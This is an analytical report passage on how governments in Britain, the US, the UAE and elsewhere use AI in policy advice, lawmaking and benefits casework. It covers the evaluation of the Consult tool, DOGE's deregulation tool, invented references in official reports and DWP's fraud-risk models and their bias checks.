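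A chatbot could also save frontline staff less time. Heloise Dunlop, a researcher at the Institute for Government, told Bowie that a work coach still has back-to-back appointments with claimants, and that AI can't inspect a vehicle for a vehicle inspector. These limits probably explain some very low scores, and they would remain even if everybody had a full licence.

Officials who meet people by appointment can also use AI. English and Welsh probation officers have a government-built tool that transcribes their meetings with offenders. Bowie reports that it summarised more than 150,000 meetings between October 2025 and February 2026 and saved over 25,000 hours, or about ten minutes a meeting. But a department had to build and introduce this tool, whereas a policy adviser could start with whatever AI was on her phone.

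Access and the type of work probably both matter, but the evidence isn't good enough to show how much each contributes. Far more staff now have an approved chatbot, so if access was the larger cause, the gap between the Treasury and the benefits department should narrow in the next People Survey. If the gap stays as wide, the nature of frontline work is the better explanation.

### Time saved and influence on decisions

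None of these surveys shows how much AI affected what officials decided. Suppose one Treasury official saves two hours a week by using Copilot to write up her meetings, but no budget changes as a result. Her colleague saves perhaps ten minutes by asking it for the best three ways to cut the cost of a grant, and puts all three in a note to the minister. Neither he nor the minister thinks of a fourth option that would have been fairer. The People Survey would count the first official among those who benefit from AI and leave out the second.

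Most of the uses that officials report are closer to the first example. In DWP's trial, the most common were writing meeting notes, searching for information and summarising documents. Users told interviewers that they checked and edited the results and took more care with unfamiliar topics. However, they were most confident in Copilot's accuracy when they already knew the material. Omissions from a summary are much harder to notice if you haven't read the original, and people usually ask for summaries of things they haven't read.

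Some AI use reaches the papers that ministers see. In May 2026 the department of Northern Ireland's First Minister and deputy First Minister, who jointly lead its government, said it had used AI over the previous year to help draft and refine briefing materials and to assist with research (McGlone 2026, *AQW 44967/22-27*). The department used general tools, not the software designed for policy work that some governments now also have. It did not say how many briefings were involved or whether any advice had changed.

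In November 2026, a fellow train passenger photographed an aide to Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, using ChatGPT on a speech for the Welsh Labour conference. The aide was asking how to make it "a little more emotive", according to Lloyd (2026), in *No 10 says PM writes 'most of his own speeches'*. Burnham's office replied that he wrote most of his own speeches and that the aide had wanted feedback on a finished draft. The final speech did not include the suggestions, according to a Press Association report cited in New Vision's *UK govt says PM's speeches are mostly all his own work* (2026).

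If that account is right, ChatGPT had no effect on what Burnham said, and a request to make a speech more moving has little to do with policy. The episode is good evidence that people very close to a head of government use public chatbots, but one photograph can't show how often. The public learned of it only because someone on the train took that photograph. If an aide at a desk in Downing Street had asked the same chatbot which of two policies to recommend, outsiders would probably have found no trace of it.

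The British government also collected no data on how many written answers to Parliament its officials had researched or drafted with AI, the Leader of the House of Lords told a member in February 2026. She said it had no specific guidance across departments on the subject (Parallel Parliament, *Written Questions*, 2026).

Ireland is stricter about answering questions from members of parliament and the media. Irish departments said in August 2026 that civil servants could use certain AI tools, but not to generate these answers (Hosford, 2026, *Government departments deny using AI to answer questions*). The ban does not cover all official writing. A year earlier, one department issued a new policy encouraging staff to use generative AI more, and its minister mentioned research, first drafts and "supporting decision making" as possible uses (The Irish Times, 2025, *Artificial intelligence to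 be used in drafting Government department documents*).

An Irish official may therefore be free to use a chatbot for an internal policy paper but not for the minister's reply to a parliamentary question about that policy. Dáil members had asked more than 41,000 questions by early June 2026, up from 29,000 in the same period of 2025. *AI creating Dáil 'bottleneck' due to surge in parliamentary questions being asked* (Burne, 2026) links the increase to AI.

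## AI in policy analysis, law drafting and strategy, 2023 to 2026

Some governments have gone beyond giving policy advisers general chatbots and started to build AI into policymaking itself. British departments use it to sort replies to public consultations, American agencies have used it to draft regulations, and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) wants to use it to write laws. The evidence ranges from a leader's announcement to published tests, so it helps to grade each case as announced, used, or shown to have changed a decision.

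| Case | Task for the AI | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Consult, Britain | Sort replies to consultations | Used |
| Regulatory Intelligence Office, UAE | Help to draft and update laws | Announced, in development |
| Cabinet adviser, UAE | Advise ministers | Announced |
| Deregulation tool, US | Pick out rules to abolish | Used |
| Transport rules, US | Draft regulations | Used for at least one draft |
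| Claude in the Venezuela operation | Unknown | Reportedly used |
| Reports with invented references | Research or writing | Used in one case, very likely in others |

None of them clearly reaches the highest grade. That is only weak evidence that AI has had no influence, because a policy has many causes and nobody can observe what would have been decided without AI.

### Where a model can tilt the result

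*The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026) divides policymaking into collecting information, interpreting it, synthesising it and drafting. CRAFT stands for control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency. The paper gives advice rather than test results, but its division is useful because a model's mistakes are easier to catch in some of these tasks than in others.

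When a model collects evidence, an official can open each source and check that it exists and supports the point, but she can't easily check what the model missed. Fourie and colleagues warn that a model's output will largely lack whatever its training text lacks, and that this text comes mostly from a few languages and countries. An adviser looking for ways to reduce school absence might get a good list of American schemes but miss a better one in Brazil.

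The evidence may also be fake. In 2023 the British health department received almost 120,000 replies to a public consultation on smoking and youth vaping. It excluded 77% of them from its analysis because it judged that bots had generated them, and nearly all of these bot replies opposed restrictions on vapes, according to Bowthorpe (2026), in *Most responses to smoking bill consultation ‘generated by AI bots’*.

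Sorting replies or documents into themes is harder to check, because there is no single correct list of themes. *AI archetypes for policy analysis* (Leam, 2026) reports an experiment in which Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle analysed 63 United Nations documents in four ways. Five experts analysed them by hand and noticed unstated assumptions that the models missed. A statistical program produced 14 rough topics with no supporting quotations. A customised version of ChatGPT labelled 713 points, each with a quotation, from which the researchers built 12 themes. An automated script labelled 473 points and produced 57 overlapping themes, which the researchers cut to nine.

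The researchers had to write rules for merging 57 themes into nine, and Turobov and Coyle argue that whoever writes those rules decides which themes exist. Suppose 20% of replies to a consultation object to a plan's cost, 15% to its effect on disabled people and 12% to its effect on carers. Merging the last two groups could create a theme covering up to 27% of replies and push cost out of first place. Somebody would still have to choose how to merge themes with newer models, even though they would surely read replies better than the 2024 models in the experiment.

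Officials can check AI summaries against a sample of the original documents, but they may miss omissions if the sample is small. If a model drops an important caveat from 5% of the documents it summarises, an official who checks 20 summaries has a 36% chance of finding no omissions. She would need to check 59 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

A comparison of options can go wrong even when every fact in it is right. Suppose a chatbot scores two schemes out of ten:

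| | Low cost | People helped | Score if cost counts for 60% | Score if both count equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheme A | 8 | 4 | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Scheme B | 5 | 8 | 6.2 | 6.5 |

Which scheme is best depends on how much weight cost is given, which is a political choice. If an official asks a model for the best scheme without making that choice first, the answer will rest on weights she didn't set and may not see. She can ask for the weights and change them, but that won't reveal a third scheme the model left out. Fourie and colleagues also point out that a model picks each word partly by chance, so the same question may get a different answer the next time it is asked.

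Human policymaking doesn't set a very high standard, though. In *How AI can transform policymaking*, Gilbert (2026) describes seeing a few men in Downing Street create a policy overnight, ready to announce in the morning. Gilbert, who used to run the British government's Incubator for AI, blames most policy failures on nobody having asked the questions that would have exposed the flaws. A model could help by listing objections to a minister's favourite idea, even if the list is incomplete.

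Fourie and colleagues think drafting is perhaps what language models currently do best. A lawyer can read every sentence of a draft and needs to, because changing "must" to "may" turns an agency's duty into a choice. The paper recommends fuller disclosure as a model's role moves from correcting grammar to contributing substance. It accordingly discloses that a language model helped gather and synthesise its sources and wrote the first draft of its table of principles.

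### A trial with policy researchers

*How can LLMs Support Policy Researchers?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool that collects online discussions, pulls out relevant quotes and groups them into themes. Eleven experienced policy researchers spent 10 to 15 minutes on one topic with the tool and another 10 to 15 minutes on a second topic with their usual methods. The topics were climate change and children's use of social media, and the order varied at random.

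On average, participants noted two more themes with the tool. Of the 11 participants, seven rated its speed positively and eight its ease of analysis. Data quality got the worst ratings. Participants wanted to know the gender, race and location of the people quoted, but the quotes came from Reddit, which doesn't record these details. The extra themes are not very impressive, since the tool gives users a ready-made list of themes and the count doesn't measure whether they were important or correct.

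The team then tried the method on a much larger scale to find out what Americans think AI will do to the economy. A model picked 288 Reddit forums and extracted 122,191 quotes from 5.49 million entries. Separately, a chatbot interviewed 1,058 American adults. As a benchmark, the researchers read six reports from organisations such as Gallup and the Pew Research Center and listed 22 themes by hand.

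Of the 22 themes in the reports, the tool found 16 in the Reddit posts, 16 in the interviews and 18 across the two. It also found 13 themes that the reports lacked, including support for a universal basic income. This is a good result for a quick first look at a topic, although the team itself judged which themes matched.

The results also depended heavily on the source. Opinions about what government should do made up 26% of the interview quotes but 1.3% of the Reddit quotes, at least partly because the chatbot had instructions to ask for them. A minister who saw only the Reddit analysis might conclude that hardly anybody wanted the government to act. The interviews missed concerns about mental health at work and the fairness of AI in hiring, which the interview guide did not cover.

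Liu and colleagues put the cost of using the tool to produce a report on 10,000 posts at $150 to $300, while participants gave figures of $4,000 to $80,000 for listening sessions and surveys. But a well-designed survey can estimate what share of the population holds an opinion, which neither of the team's sources can do.

### How Consult works

The Incubator for AI, a team of engineers inside the British government, built Consult to sort the public's replies to government consultations. Consult is a much better documented case because the team has published tests on real consultations. Britain holds around 600 consultations a year, and some draw more than 100,000 replies.

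A public record from DSIT, the science department, describes the steps as of May 2025. A language model first judged whether each reply agreed with the proposal. It then identified topics in batches of replies, merged duplicates and reworded the topics neutrally. Finally, it marked which topics applied to each reply. Policy officials can now add, split, merge or delete topics before that last step, and a dashboard then shows them how often each topic came up.

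The Incubator measures accuracy with a score called F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when Consult either misses a theme or adds a wrong one. Suppose a reviewer gives a reply themes A, B and C, and Consult gives it only A and B. Everything Consult assigned was right, so its precision is 1. It found two of the three themes, so its recall is 2/3. F1 is twice the product of precision and recall, divided by their sum:

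$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 1 \times \tfrac{2}{3}}{1 + \tfrac{2}{3}} = 0.8$$

The main results, averaged over many replies, were:

| Consultation | Replies where reviewers changed nothing | F1, Consult against reviewers | F1, reviewers against each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmetic procedures, Scotland | 60% | 0.76 | Not measured |
| Water industry | 64–69% | 0.79 and 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Disability benefits | 73% | 0.82 | 0.71 |

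The Scottish figures come from Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025), in *Consult Evaluation*, and the shares for water come from a summary by the Incubator for AI. In the benefits test, which was the largest, 125 people checked 87,738 answers to individual questions. The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), which reports that test, concludes that Consult agreed with people more than they agreed with each other.

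That comparison overstates Consult's performance. The reviewers saw its themes already ticked and decided whether to change them, so some may have accepted themes they would not have chosen themselves. They usually spent less than 20 seconds on an answer.

Reviewers could agree with each other less than with Consult even if its suggestions were mediocre, because two people who separately edit the same draft usually end up further from each other than from the draft. If each reviewer independently changes Consult's themes on 27% of answers, each agrees with Consult on 73%, but both leave the themes alone on only 53% (0.73 × 0.73). On the rest, they agree only if they happen to make the same change.

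A fairer test would have people assign themes without seeing Consult's answer. DSIT's record describes an early comparison that seems to have done this. Two policy advisers labelled 200 replies to each of three questions, and a senior adviser decided the right answers. Consult matched her answers on 62% of themes, while the two advisers matched them on 70 to 73%. Consult took three minutes and people took six hours. The advisers also made procedural mistakes, such as skipping a reply, about 2.4% of the time. The test was small and the software has changed since, but the result is a reason to doubt that Consult is more accurate than people.

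Replies from a campaign website were harder to sort. In the first round of checks, Consult scored about 0.42 to 0.46 against the reviewers, who scored 0.48 against each other. In the next round, it scored 0.86 against a single reviewer. Officials may have improved the list of themes in between, as they did for the main consultation, but the report doesn't explain such a large jump.

Most of Consult's errors were omissions. In the benefits test, reviewers added 19,047 themes and removed 6,498, so about three-quarters of their corrections were additions. In Scotland, Consult also rarely flagged replies that made a point not on the list. It used the label "other" 47 times, compared with 793 times by the reviewers, though some of the reviewers' uses were mistakes.

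These errors hardly affected the ranking of common themes, with themes in the benefits test moving by half a place on average. The Incubator argues that policymakers care more about the ranking than about exact counts. That is reasonable for popular opinions, but the ranking calculation ignored any theme found in fewer than 5% of answers. A consultation can also reveal problems that affect few people, such as a rule that accidentally excludes claimants with a rare illness.

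The Incubator found almost no difference in accuracy between replies from people who reported a disability and replies from those who did not. It did not report testing whether accuracy varied with writing style. Computer Weekly reports that the Department for Transport, which runs about 55 consultations a year, has a similar tool, and that the tool's developers warn a language model may do worse on replies in poor English or slang.

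### What Consult changed

The benefits consultation covered the reforms that included the four-point rule for Personal Independence Payment. The UK's *Government Response to the Pathways to Work Consultation* explains that ministers dropped this rule while the consultation was still running. Consult's final analysis therefore can't have caused the most important decision. The government was still considering other parts of the package when it published the response.

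The government's choice of questions probably mattered more than how Consult sorted the answers. Benefits and Work, a website that advises claimants and strongly opposed the reforms, complains in *Green paper responses published as DWP switches to guerilla tactics* that the consultation never asked whether the four-point rule was a good idea. Of nearly 48,000 replies, only 14,763 answered the official questions directly. Most of the others answered questions that campaign groups had written. The department analysed those replies separately, with their own lists of themes.

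The UK government makes a stronger claim about the water industry. Its *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* credits Consult with speeding up the decision to abolish Ofwat, the water regulator for England and Wales. The tool sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results. It may well have saved time for the independent commission that reviewed the industry. But the government is praising its own product, and even if the claim is right, Consult affected the timing of the decision rather than its content.

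According to the same press release, Consult's results matched those of at least one of two groups of experts almost 83% of the time, while the two groups' results matched each other only 55% of the time. Matching either of two answers is much easier than matching one particular answer, so the comparison makes the tool look better than it should.

By 2026 Consult had supported 38 live consultations in ten departments, according to the UK government's *Innovation and prototyping*. That is about 6% of the number Britain holds in a year. Demand exceeded capacity in July, when the UK government invited teams to join a waiting list (*Consult*, 2026). The government plans to offer Consult to all central departments from 2027.

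Wider use will make full checking harder. The Scottish officials told Makinson and colleagues that they would prefer not to check every response, but did not yet trust the tool without any human checks. They also thought afterwards that they should have changed its original themes less. DSIT's record mentions unresolved legal concerns about making sure that officials properly read and consider all responses, as British courts expect in a consultation.

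### The Emirati plan to write laws with AI

The UAE has much bigger ambitions for AI in lawmaking. In April 2025 it announced a Regulatory Intelligence Office, attached to the cabinet's secretariat, to oversee a system that would combine federal and local laws, court decisions and government data. The system would suggest amendments and help draft laws. The Decoder reports that the government expected to cut lawmaking time by as much as 70%.

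That figure is a forecast, and the government did not publish a baseline for it. To save 70% of the time, AI would have to speed up steps that take at least 70% of it now. If research and drafting take half of the time and ministers' deliberations the other half, even instant research and drafting would save only 50%. The UAE General Secretariat of the Cabinet's *The General Secretariat of the Cabinet introduces its New Regulatory Intelligence Ecosystem* (2025) forecasts more vaguely that the process will shrink "from months to weeks". It leaves approving and issuing laws to human legislators.

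A government white paper presented at Davos in January 2026 describes the process in more detail. According to Pinsent Masons' *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and ‘dynamic’ regulatory regime*, a law firm's summary, software would look for gaps and conflicts between laws, draft text within limits set by people, and measure a new law's effects against chosen targets. An authorised person would stay in charge at each critical point. The white paper also puts clear and coherent law ahead of faster law, a more cautious position than the original announcement took.

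Someone still has to choose those targets. If the system measures a new employment law by the number of firms that register, it may recommend different changes than if it measures the law by injuries at work.

In November 2026, the cabinet's secretary-general, Maryam Al Hammadi, said the government was still working on the system (Al Bayan's *مريم الحمادي* (2026)). None of these accounts names a law that it helped to write. In December the government issued a decree-law that requires human review of AI-generated decisions and recommendations and bars AI from taking over the authorities' decision-making powers, according to The National's *UAE issues new rules for AI use in federal government* (2026).

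In a separate project, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the UAE's prime minister, announced in June 2025 that a "National Artificial Intelligence System" would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026. It would also advise the boards of federal bodies and state-owned companies. Headlines about an AI minister overstated the system's role, which was to analyse proposals and give advice while ministers kept the decisions. Cabinet discussions are private, so it is very hard for outsiders to find out whether the system has ever changed ministers' minds.

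### American regulations

A US federal agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and respond to the important ones before it issues a final rule, and it usually has to take the same steps to repeal one. Courts can overturn the result if the agency's reasoning is poor. AI can do much of the analysis and writing, but the agency is still legally responsible for the decision.

In July 2025 The Washington Post reported on a presentation about an "AI Deregulation Decision Tool" from DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team. DOGE planned to use the tool to find which of about 200,000 federal regulations were not required by law, and expected that about half could be eliminated. According to the presentation, the housing department had already used the tool on 1,083 sections of its rules in under two weeks. An employee there told the newspaper that the tool had made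 several errors in reading the law.

A lawyer can check whether a statute requires a rule. Deciding whether to keep a rule that the law allows but doesn't require is a policy choice, because the rule may prevent accidents or fraud. The people who design a tool to propose abolishing every such rule are making that policy choice. The housing department's use of the tool is evidence that AI is used in policy analysis, but it doesn't show how many rules the department abolished because of the tool.

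ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported in January 2026 that the transport department planned to write regulations with Google's Gemini and had already used it to draft a still-unpublished aviation rule. A presenter told staff that Gemini could do 80 to 90% of the writing. The department's top lawyer, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues that the rules only needed to be good enough, not perfect.

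The risk depends on which part of a regulation AI writes. Much of the text is background and standard legal wording, where a model could save a lot of time. The remaining 10 or 20% may include the safety limit the regulation sets. But the background also has to explain why the agency chose that limit. If a model writes the explanation after officials have decided, the public may comment on reasons that played no part in the decision.

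### Claude and the Venezuela operation

On 3 January 2026, American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas. The Wall Street Journal reported in February that the military had used Claude, Anthropic's language model, in the operation through Anthropic's partnership with the data company Palantir. The news site Axios reported that the military had used Claude during the operation as well as to prepare for it, but could not establish its exact role. Both relied on unnamed sources, and Anthropic would not say whether the military had used Claude in any particular operation.

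Claude could have summarised intelligence, translated messages or compared plans for the raid. Summarising intelligence during the raid would be operational support, whereas advising on whether to seize a foreign leader would be strategy. The reports don't suggest that Claude gave such advice, and President Trump ordered the operation. The reports are fairly good evidence that the military used a commercial language model in a very sensitive operation, but not that the model influenced the decision to launch it.

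### References to studies that don't exist

Officials and consultants have also put AI-generated text into policy documents without disclosing it. Language models sometimes make up references with plausible titles and the names of real researchers. Readers can detect these by checking whether the sources exist.

In May 2025 a US commission led by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published a report on children's health. The news outlet NOTUS found that at least seven of the studies it cited did not exist. The Washington Post then found that some of the web addresses in the report's references contained markers that OpenAI's software adds. The White House blamed formatting problems and issued a corrected version.

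In 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte wrote a report for Australia's employment department on the automated system for penalising jobseekers. Chris Rudge, a legal academic, noticed references to works that did not exist, and the report contained an invented quotation from a judge in a Robodebt case. Deloitte disclosed in a corrected version that it had used a language model, and it refunded part of its roughly A$440,000 fee. The department said the report's recommendations had not changed.

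In Canada, CBC News found at least 15 apparently invented references in a 2025 plan for schools in Newfoundland and Labrador. The plan called for the ethical use of AI. The evidence of AI use is weaker than in the other two cases, because nobody admitted it and the text contained no software markers. People also invent or garble references, though 15 in one document would be a lot.

These cases show that undisclosed AI text can pass official review, but not how often it does. Readers can catch an invented study by looking up the references, but this would not reveal that a chatbot had picked a real study because it supported the author's preferred conclusion.

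## AI in casework on orders from leaders, 2025 to 2026

Presidents, ministers and budget offices have been behind much of the recent push to use AI in casework. In these cases the order comes from the top of government, though lower levels lead in using AI. The order may set a target for AI, as in the United Arab Emirates, or only demand savings that software could help to find.

| Case | Who pushed | What they asked for | Result in casework |
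|---|---|---|---|
| UAE: AI agents | President and prime minister | Half of government services and operations in two years | Cabinet chose the first services in May 2026 |
| US: M-25-21 and DOGE | White House | Faster adoption of AI, lower costs | Fraud check on phone claims, AI phone agent |
| Britain: Universal Credit reviews | Ministers, through funding tied to savings | Less fraud and error | Model on test |
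| New Zealand: benefit decisions | The union blames the government | Unclear | More automated decisions |
| Britain: probation notes | Justice ministry | Less note-taking | Over 150,000 meetings summarised |

### The Emirati plan for AI agents

The UAE issued the clearest order. In April 2026 the prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, announced that half of the federal government's sectors, services and operations would move to AI agents within two years. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* gives the aim as "autonomous execution and decision-making" and attributes the directive to the president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed. Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, a deputy prime minister, oversees the project. Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister of cabinet affairs, chairs the taskforce that must carry it out.

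The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI* reports that the government will judge ministers by the speed of adoption, the quality of the work and their mastery of AI. This gives ministers a personal reason to hurry, especially as speed is much easier to measure than quality. In May the cabinet told each ministry and federal body to form a team under its minister or head, according to the Dubai Media Office's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves federal framework*. These teams will set targets and choose the indicators for assessing the change, so the people being assessed will help decide how they are measured.

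The same cabinet meeting approved the first services to move, in four categories covering citizens, residents, businesses and the general public. The announcement named no individual services, and the categories are so broad that they could include both an agent that renews a trade licence and one that decides a claim for social support. The cabinet also launched a programme to train 80,000 federal employees, from ministers to new recruits, to use agents.

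The 50% target is inexact because it doesn't specify how many applicants the change must affect. Suppose a ministry runs ten services and one receives 90% of applications. The ministry could hand the five least used services to agents and report that it had moved half, although at least nine in ten applicants would notice no difference. If it moved only the busiest service, it would report 10% but change the experience of almost all applicants.

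Agents also need data, and in April the cabinet approved a policy of collecting information once and sharing it between government bodies. People would no longer have to prove the same fact to several offices, but a wrong entry could affect every service that relies on it, much as out-of-date databases affected South African grant applicants.

On 14 June Sheikh Mohammed announced a Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data, which reports to the cabinet. Morgan Lewis' *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026), a law firm's briefing, explains that the authority merges the government's AI office, the digital government arm of the telecoms regulator and a data office that never became fully operational. The minister of state for AI leads the authority, which will set AI policy and make sure that federal bodies comply, so it has to both promote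 the technology and police it. Lawyers hope it will finish the rules needed to apply the country's 2021 data protection law, which were still missing in June. Those rules would mainly help people in their dealings with companies, since the law exempts government bodies.

The decree-law of December 2026, which requires human review of AI-generated decisions, is hard to reconcile with the promise of autonomous decision-making. If an agent prepares 1,000 permit decisions a day and an official spends three minutes on each, she can review 140 in a seven-hour day, so the office needs eight reviewers. If she spends 20 seconds on each, she can get through all 1,000, but she will barely read them. How much work the agents save will depend largely on what counts as a review.

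The announcements of April, May and June describe targets and structures, but none gives the number of services that agents already run. The deadline is April 2028, so December 2026 is too early to call the plan a success or a failure. The share of applications that agents decide and how often officials or courts reverse those decisions would be more useful figures than a count of converted services, which would not be enough to judge the plan.

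### American orders and benefits offices

The American instruction was broader. In April 2025 the White House budget office, OMB, issued memo M-25-21, which told agencies to remove obstacles to using AI. Large agencies had 180 days to publish a strategy. For high-impact uses, agencies had a year to apply minimum safeguards, including testing before launch, human oversight and a way for people to appeal. If a tool did not meet these requirements, the agency had to stop using it unless its own chief AI officer granted a waiver.

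M-25-21 did not require any agency to automate a particular benefit. Some of the benefits tools among the 3,611 entries in the 2025 federal inventory may exist because of the memo, but agencies had surely planned others for years. The inventory doesn't record who asked for a tool, so its growth is weak evidence of the memo's effect.

DOGE had a more direct route into agencies, which had to take in its teams. President Trump created DOGE on 20 January 2025 with an order that called for modern software and greater efficiency. According to the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, DOGE repeatedly claimed that the federal government can and will be automated. Agencies announced "AI-first" strategies after a hiring freeze and thousands of departures.

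Under this pressure, the Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits, began running an automatic fraud check on phone claims in April 2025, after DOGE and the White House had blamed phone calls for a lot of fraud. The following month, Nextgov/FCW, a news site about government technology, obtained internal documents showing that the check had found two probable frauds in more than 110,000 claims, and that retirement claims were being processed 25% more slowly. The check is an example of leaders ordering automation for a problem that turned out to be tiny, though it may not have used machine learning.

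The agency also expanded an AI phone agent on its national helpline in 2025. Former officials told KFF Health News that the agency had tested the bot under President Biden and shelved it because it didn't work well enough. The new leaders praised it. The software may have improved since the test, but if the former officials are right, the change of leaders did at least as much to bring it into use as any change in the technology.

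DOGE's best-documented AI failure involved decisions about individual firms' contracts rather than people's benefit claims. ProPublica reported in June 2025 that a DOGE engineer had used a language model to pick Department of Veterans Affairs contracts for cancellation. The model processed only the opening pages of each contract. Its output valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, when some were worth as little as $35,000. The department said its staff reviewed contracts before cancelling any.

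The Roosevelt Institute expects the most immediate effects at the state and local level, where officials handle food assistance and unemployment claims. Staff shortages often create the pressure to automate there, so a hiring freeze can have the same effect as an order to automate, even if nobody mentions AI. Idaho's head of human resources told The New York Times that she was looking for ways to provide services with fewer people, especially when enrolling people in benefits.

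Indiana tried something similar well before chatbots. It used online forms and a call centre to replace experienced caseworkers' interviews with people seeking food assistance or Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. New call-centre staff couldn't handle the difficult cases or keep up with the paperwork, and denials rose by 50%. The remaining state employees had to correct the mistakes, and many burned out and left. Still, if a state can't fill its caseworker vacancies, people may face long waits without automation.

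Orders from leaders explain only some of the AI use in American government. In an October 2023 survey, mayors reported that 2% of cities used AI. In September 2024, another survey found that more than half of senior government workers used it regularly. The Roosevelt Institute suggests that the gap arises partly because some staff try AI on their own, outside official projects. That is plausible, but the surveys were also nearly a year apart and asked different people about different things.

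### Choosing Universal Credit claims to review

British ministers promised in January 2025 to "mainline AI into the veins" of the nation, as Bowie recalls, but gave little detail. A year and a half later, MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee reported in *Rewiring the state* (2026) that they had found no clear plan for achieving the government's digital vision. They also warned that talk of saving £45 billion a year was confusing and demoralising civil servants.

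In benefits the pressure was much more specific. In 2024–25, 9.7% of the money spent on Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for working-age people with low or no income, was overpaid through fraud or error. The government has set aside £6.7 billion over nine years for the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) to reduce fraud and error across all benefits. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) explains that the government provided the money on the basis that it would produce savings, which official budget forecasts already include.

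Much of the saving is supposed to come from Targeted Case Review, in which officials check existing Universal Credit claims. A claimant under review usually has to answer questions and send documents such as bank statements, and may lose the payment if she doesn't respond. The programme started in February 2022 with seven reviewers. By early 2025 it had thousands of DWP staff and about 2,600 more from a contractor. In *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, the first empirical study of the scheme, Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026) expect millions of claimants to go through a review in the coming years.

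By March 2025 reviewers had checked 1.15 million claims and saved an estimated £581 million, or about £505 a claim. DWP expects to save £13.6 billion by March 2030. At that rate, saving the remaining £13 billion would take nearly 26 million reviews, several times the number of Universal Credit claims. This calculation is crude, because savings per review could grow as the programme matures, but it shows why the department would want to choose its cases better.

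In 2024–25, 20% of the reviewed claims were incorrect, below the 24% the department had expected. A random sample for its annual statistics had also found errors in 24% of claims, but it counted mistakes as small as 10p, while the reviews looked for bigger ones. If a model raised the hit rate from 20% to 30%, officials would need 667 reviews instead of 1,000 to find 200 incorrect claims, and the number of people with correct claims who were reviewed would fall from 800 to 467. That reduction is the best argument for a model, but claimants benefit only if the department does fewer reviews, and its savings target gives it a reason to do just as many and find more incorrect claims.

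In December 2024 a minister told Parliament that DWP did not use algorithmic risk scoring to select cases for Targeted Case Review (Parallel Parliament, *Universal Credit*, 2024). By November 2026 DWP was testing an AI model for that purpose, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). The department says the model only helps to select cases and staff will make all decisions. Researchers have warned that the model could disadvantage some claimants.

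This use of AI counts as routine casework, even if staff make every decision, because a review places demands on the claimant from the start.

Parliament has struggled to get figures on this kind of selection. In October 2026 the Conservative MP Ben Spencer asked how many claims AI or machine-learning models had referred for investigation each year since 2023, how many referrals officials had upheld, and how the rates differed between groups. The answer, published in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave no referral figures and said the department does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". This answer and the later news about the test can both be true, because a case review is not a fraud investigation. But the distinction may not matter much to a claimant who has two weeks to find four months of bank statements.

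A minister said in February 2026 that DWP uses automated decision-making in some areas of the benefits system. He added that the department tells people when software may have made a decision in their case and how to ask for a human review (Parallel Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026)).

### Bias checks on the earlier model

DWP already had one machine-learning model in use for Universal Credit. New claimants can ask for a repayable advance to live on until their first payment. The model scores each request for fraud risk before the department pays, and a caseworker reviews the high-risk ones and approves or refuses them. The checks on this model are the best available guide to what could go wrong with the new one, though the two do different jobs.

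The department published a detailed fairness analysis in July 2025, after years of pressure from MPs and campaigners. It found that the model referred older claimants and non-UK nationals too often. The National Audit Office reports the age problem from 45, while *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) reports it from 35. Referrals of older people were less likely to be correct. The model also referred non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, but caseworkers refused the same share of referrals in both groups.

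In an invented example, the model refers 50 of 1,000 requests from UK nationals and 100 of 1,000 from non-UK nationals. If caseworkers refuse 20% of the referrals in each group, the flags are equally accurate for both, but 40 UK nationals and 80 non-UK nationals face a check that finds nothing. As in Amsterdam, whether that is unfair depends on the measure used. The refusals are also judgements by caseworkers, who may share the model's bias.

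British equality law protects nine characteristics, including race, sex and disability, but DWP had enough data to test for bias on only one of them, age. Amnesty International told MPs that the department may have created systems that are "untestable for discrimination". Collecting more data about claimants' ethnicity or religion would make testing easier but would also give a fraud department more sensitive information about them.

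DWP found the model about three times better at identifying risk than a random sample. Most of its flags could still be wrong. For example, if caseworkers would refuse two in every 100 requests picked at random, they would refuse six in every 100 that the model flagged, and the other 94 people would have had an unnecessary check. The department concluded that it was reasonable to keep using the model and promised to retrain it.

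The model saved less than £5 million over three years by identifying about 7,000 requests that caseworkers then refused. Other controls prevented far more fraud. The department did not tell Trendall what the model had cost. Its public record of the model has redactions in 17 fields, including how it collects and shares data. The department argues that fraudsters could exploit the details. That is a reasonable worry about the exact signs of fraud, but it is harder to see why the quantity of data would help them much.

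### Job cuts and automation in New Zealand

New Zealand's largest trade union, the Public Service Association, objects to the Ministry of Social Development automating more of its benefit decisions. According to the union's *Rushed law changes, and automated decision-making on top of job cuts* (2026), the ministry is speeding up its use of automated decision-making to notify people of changes to their benefits and will increasingly use AI. Much of this may be software with fixed rules. The union blames the government's agenda but doesn't claim that a minister ordered a particular system.

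The PSA worries most that the ministry has lost hundreds of staff and no longer has enough people to monitor the software. It points to recent mistakes. After Parliament rushed through a law change in 2025, the ministry was swamped with paperwork and some people wrongly lost their payments. Thousands of pensioners also missed a winter heating payment.

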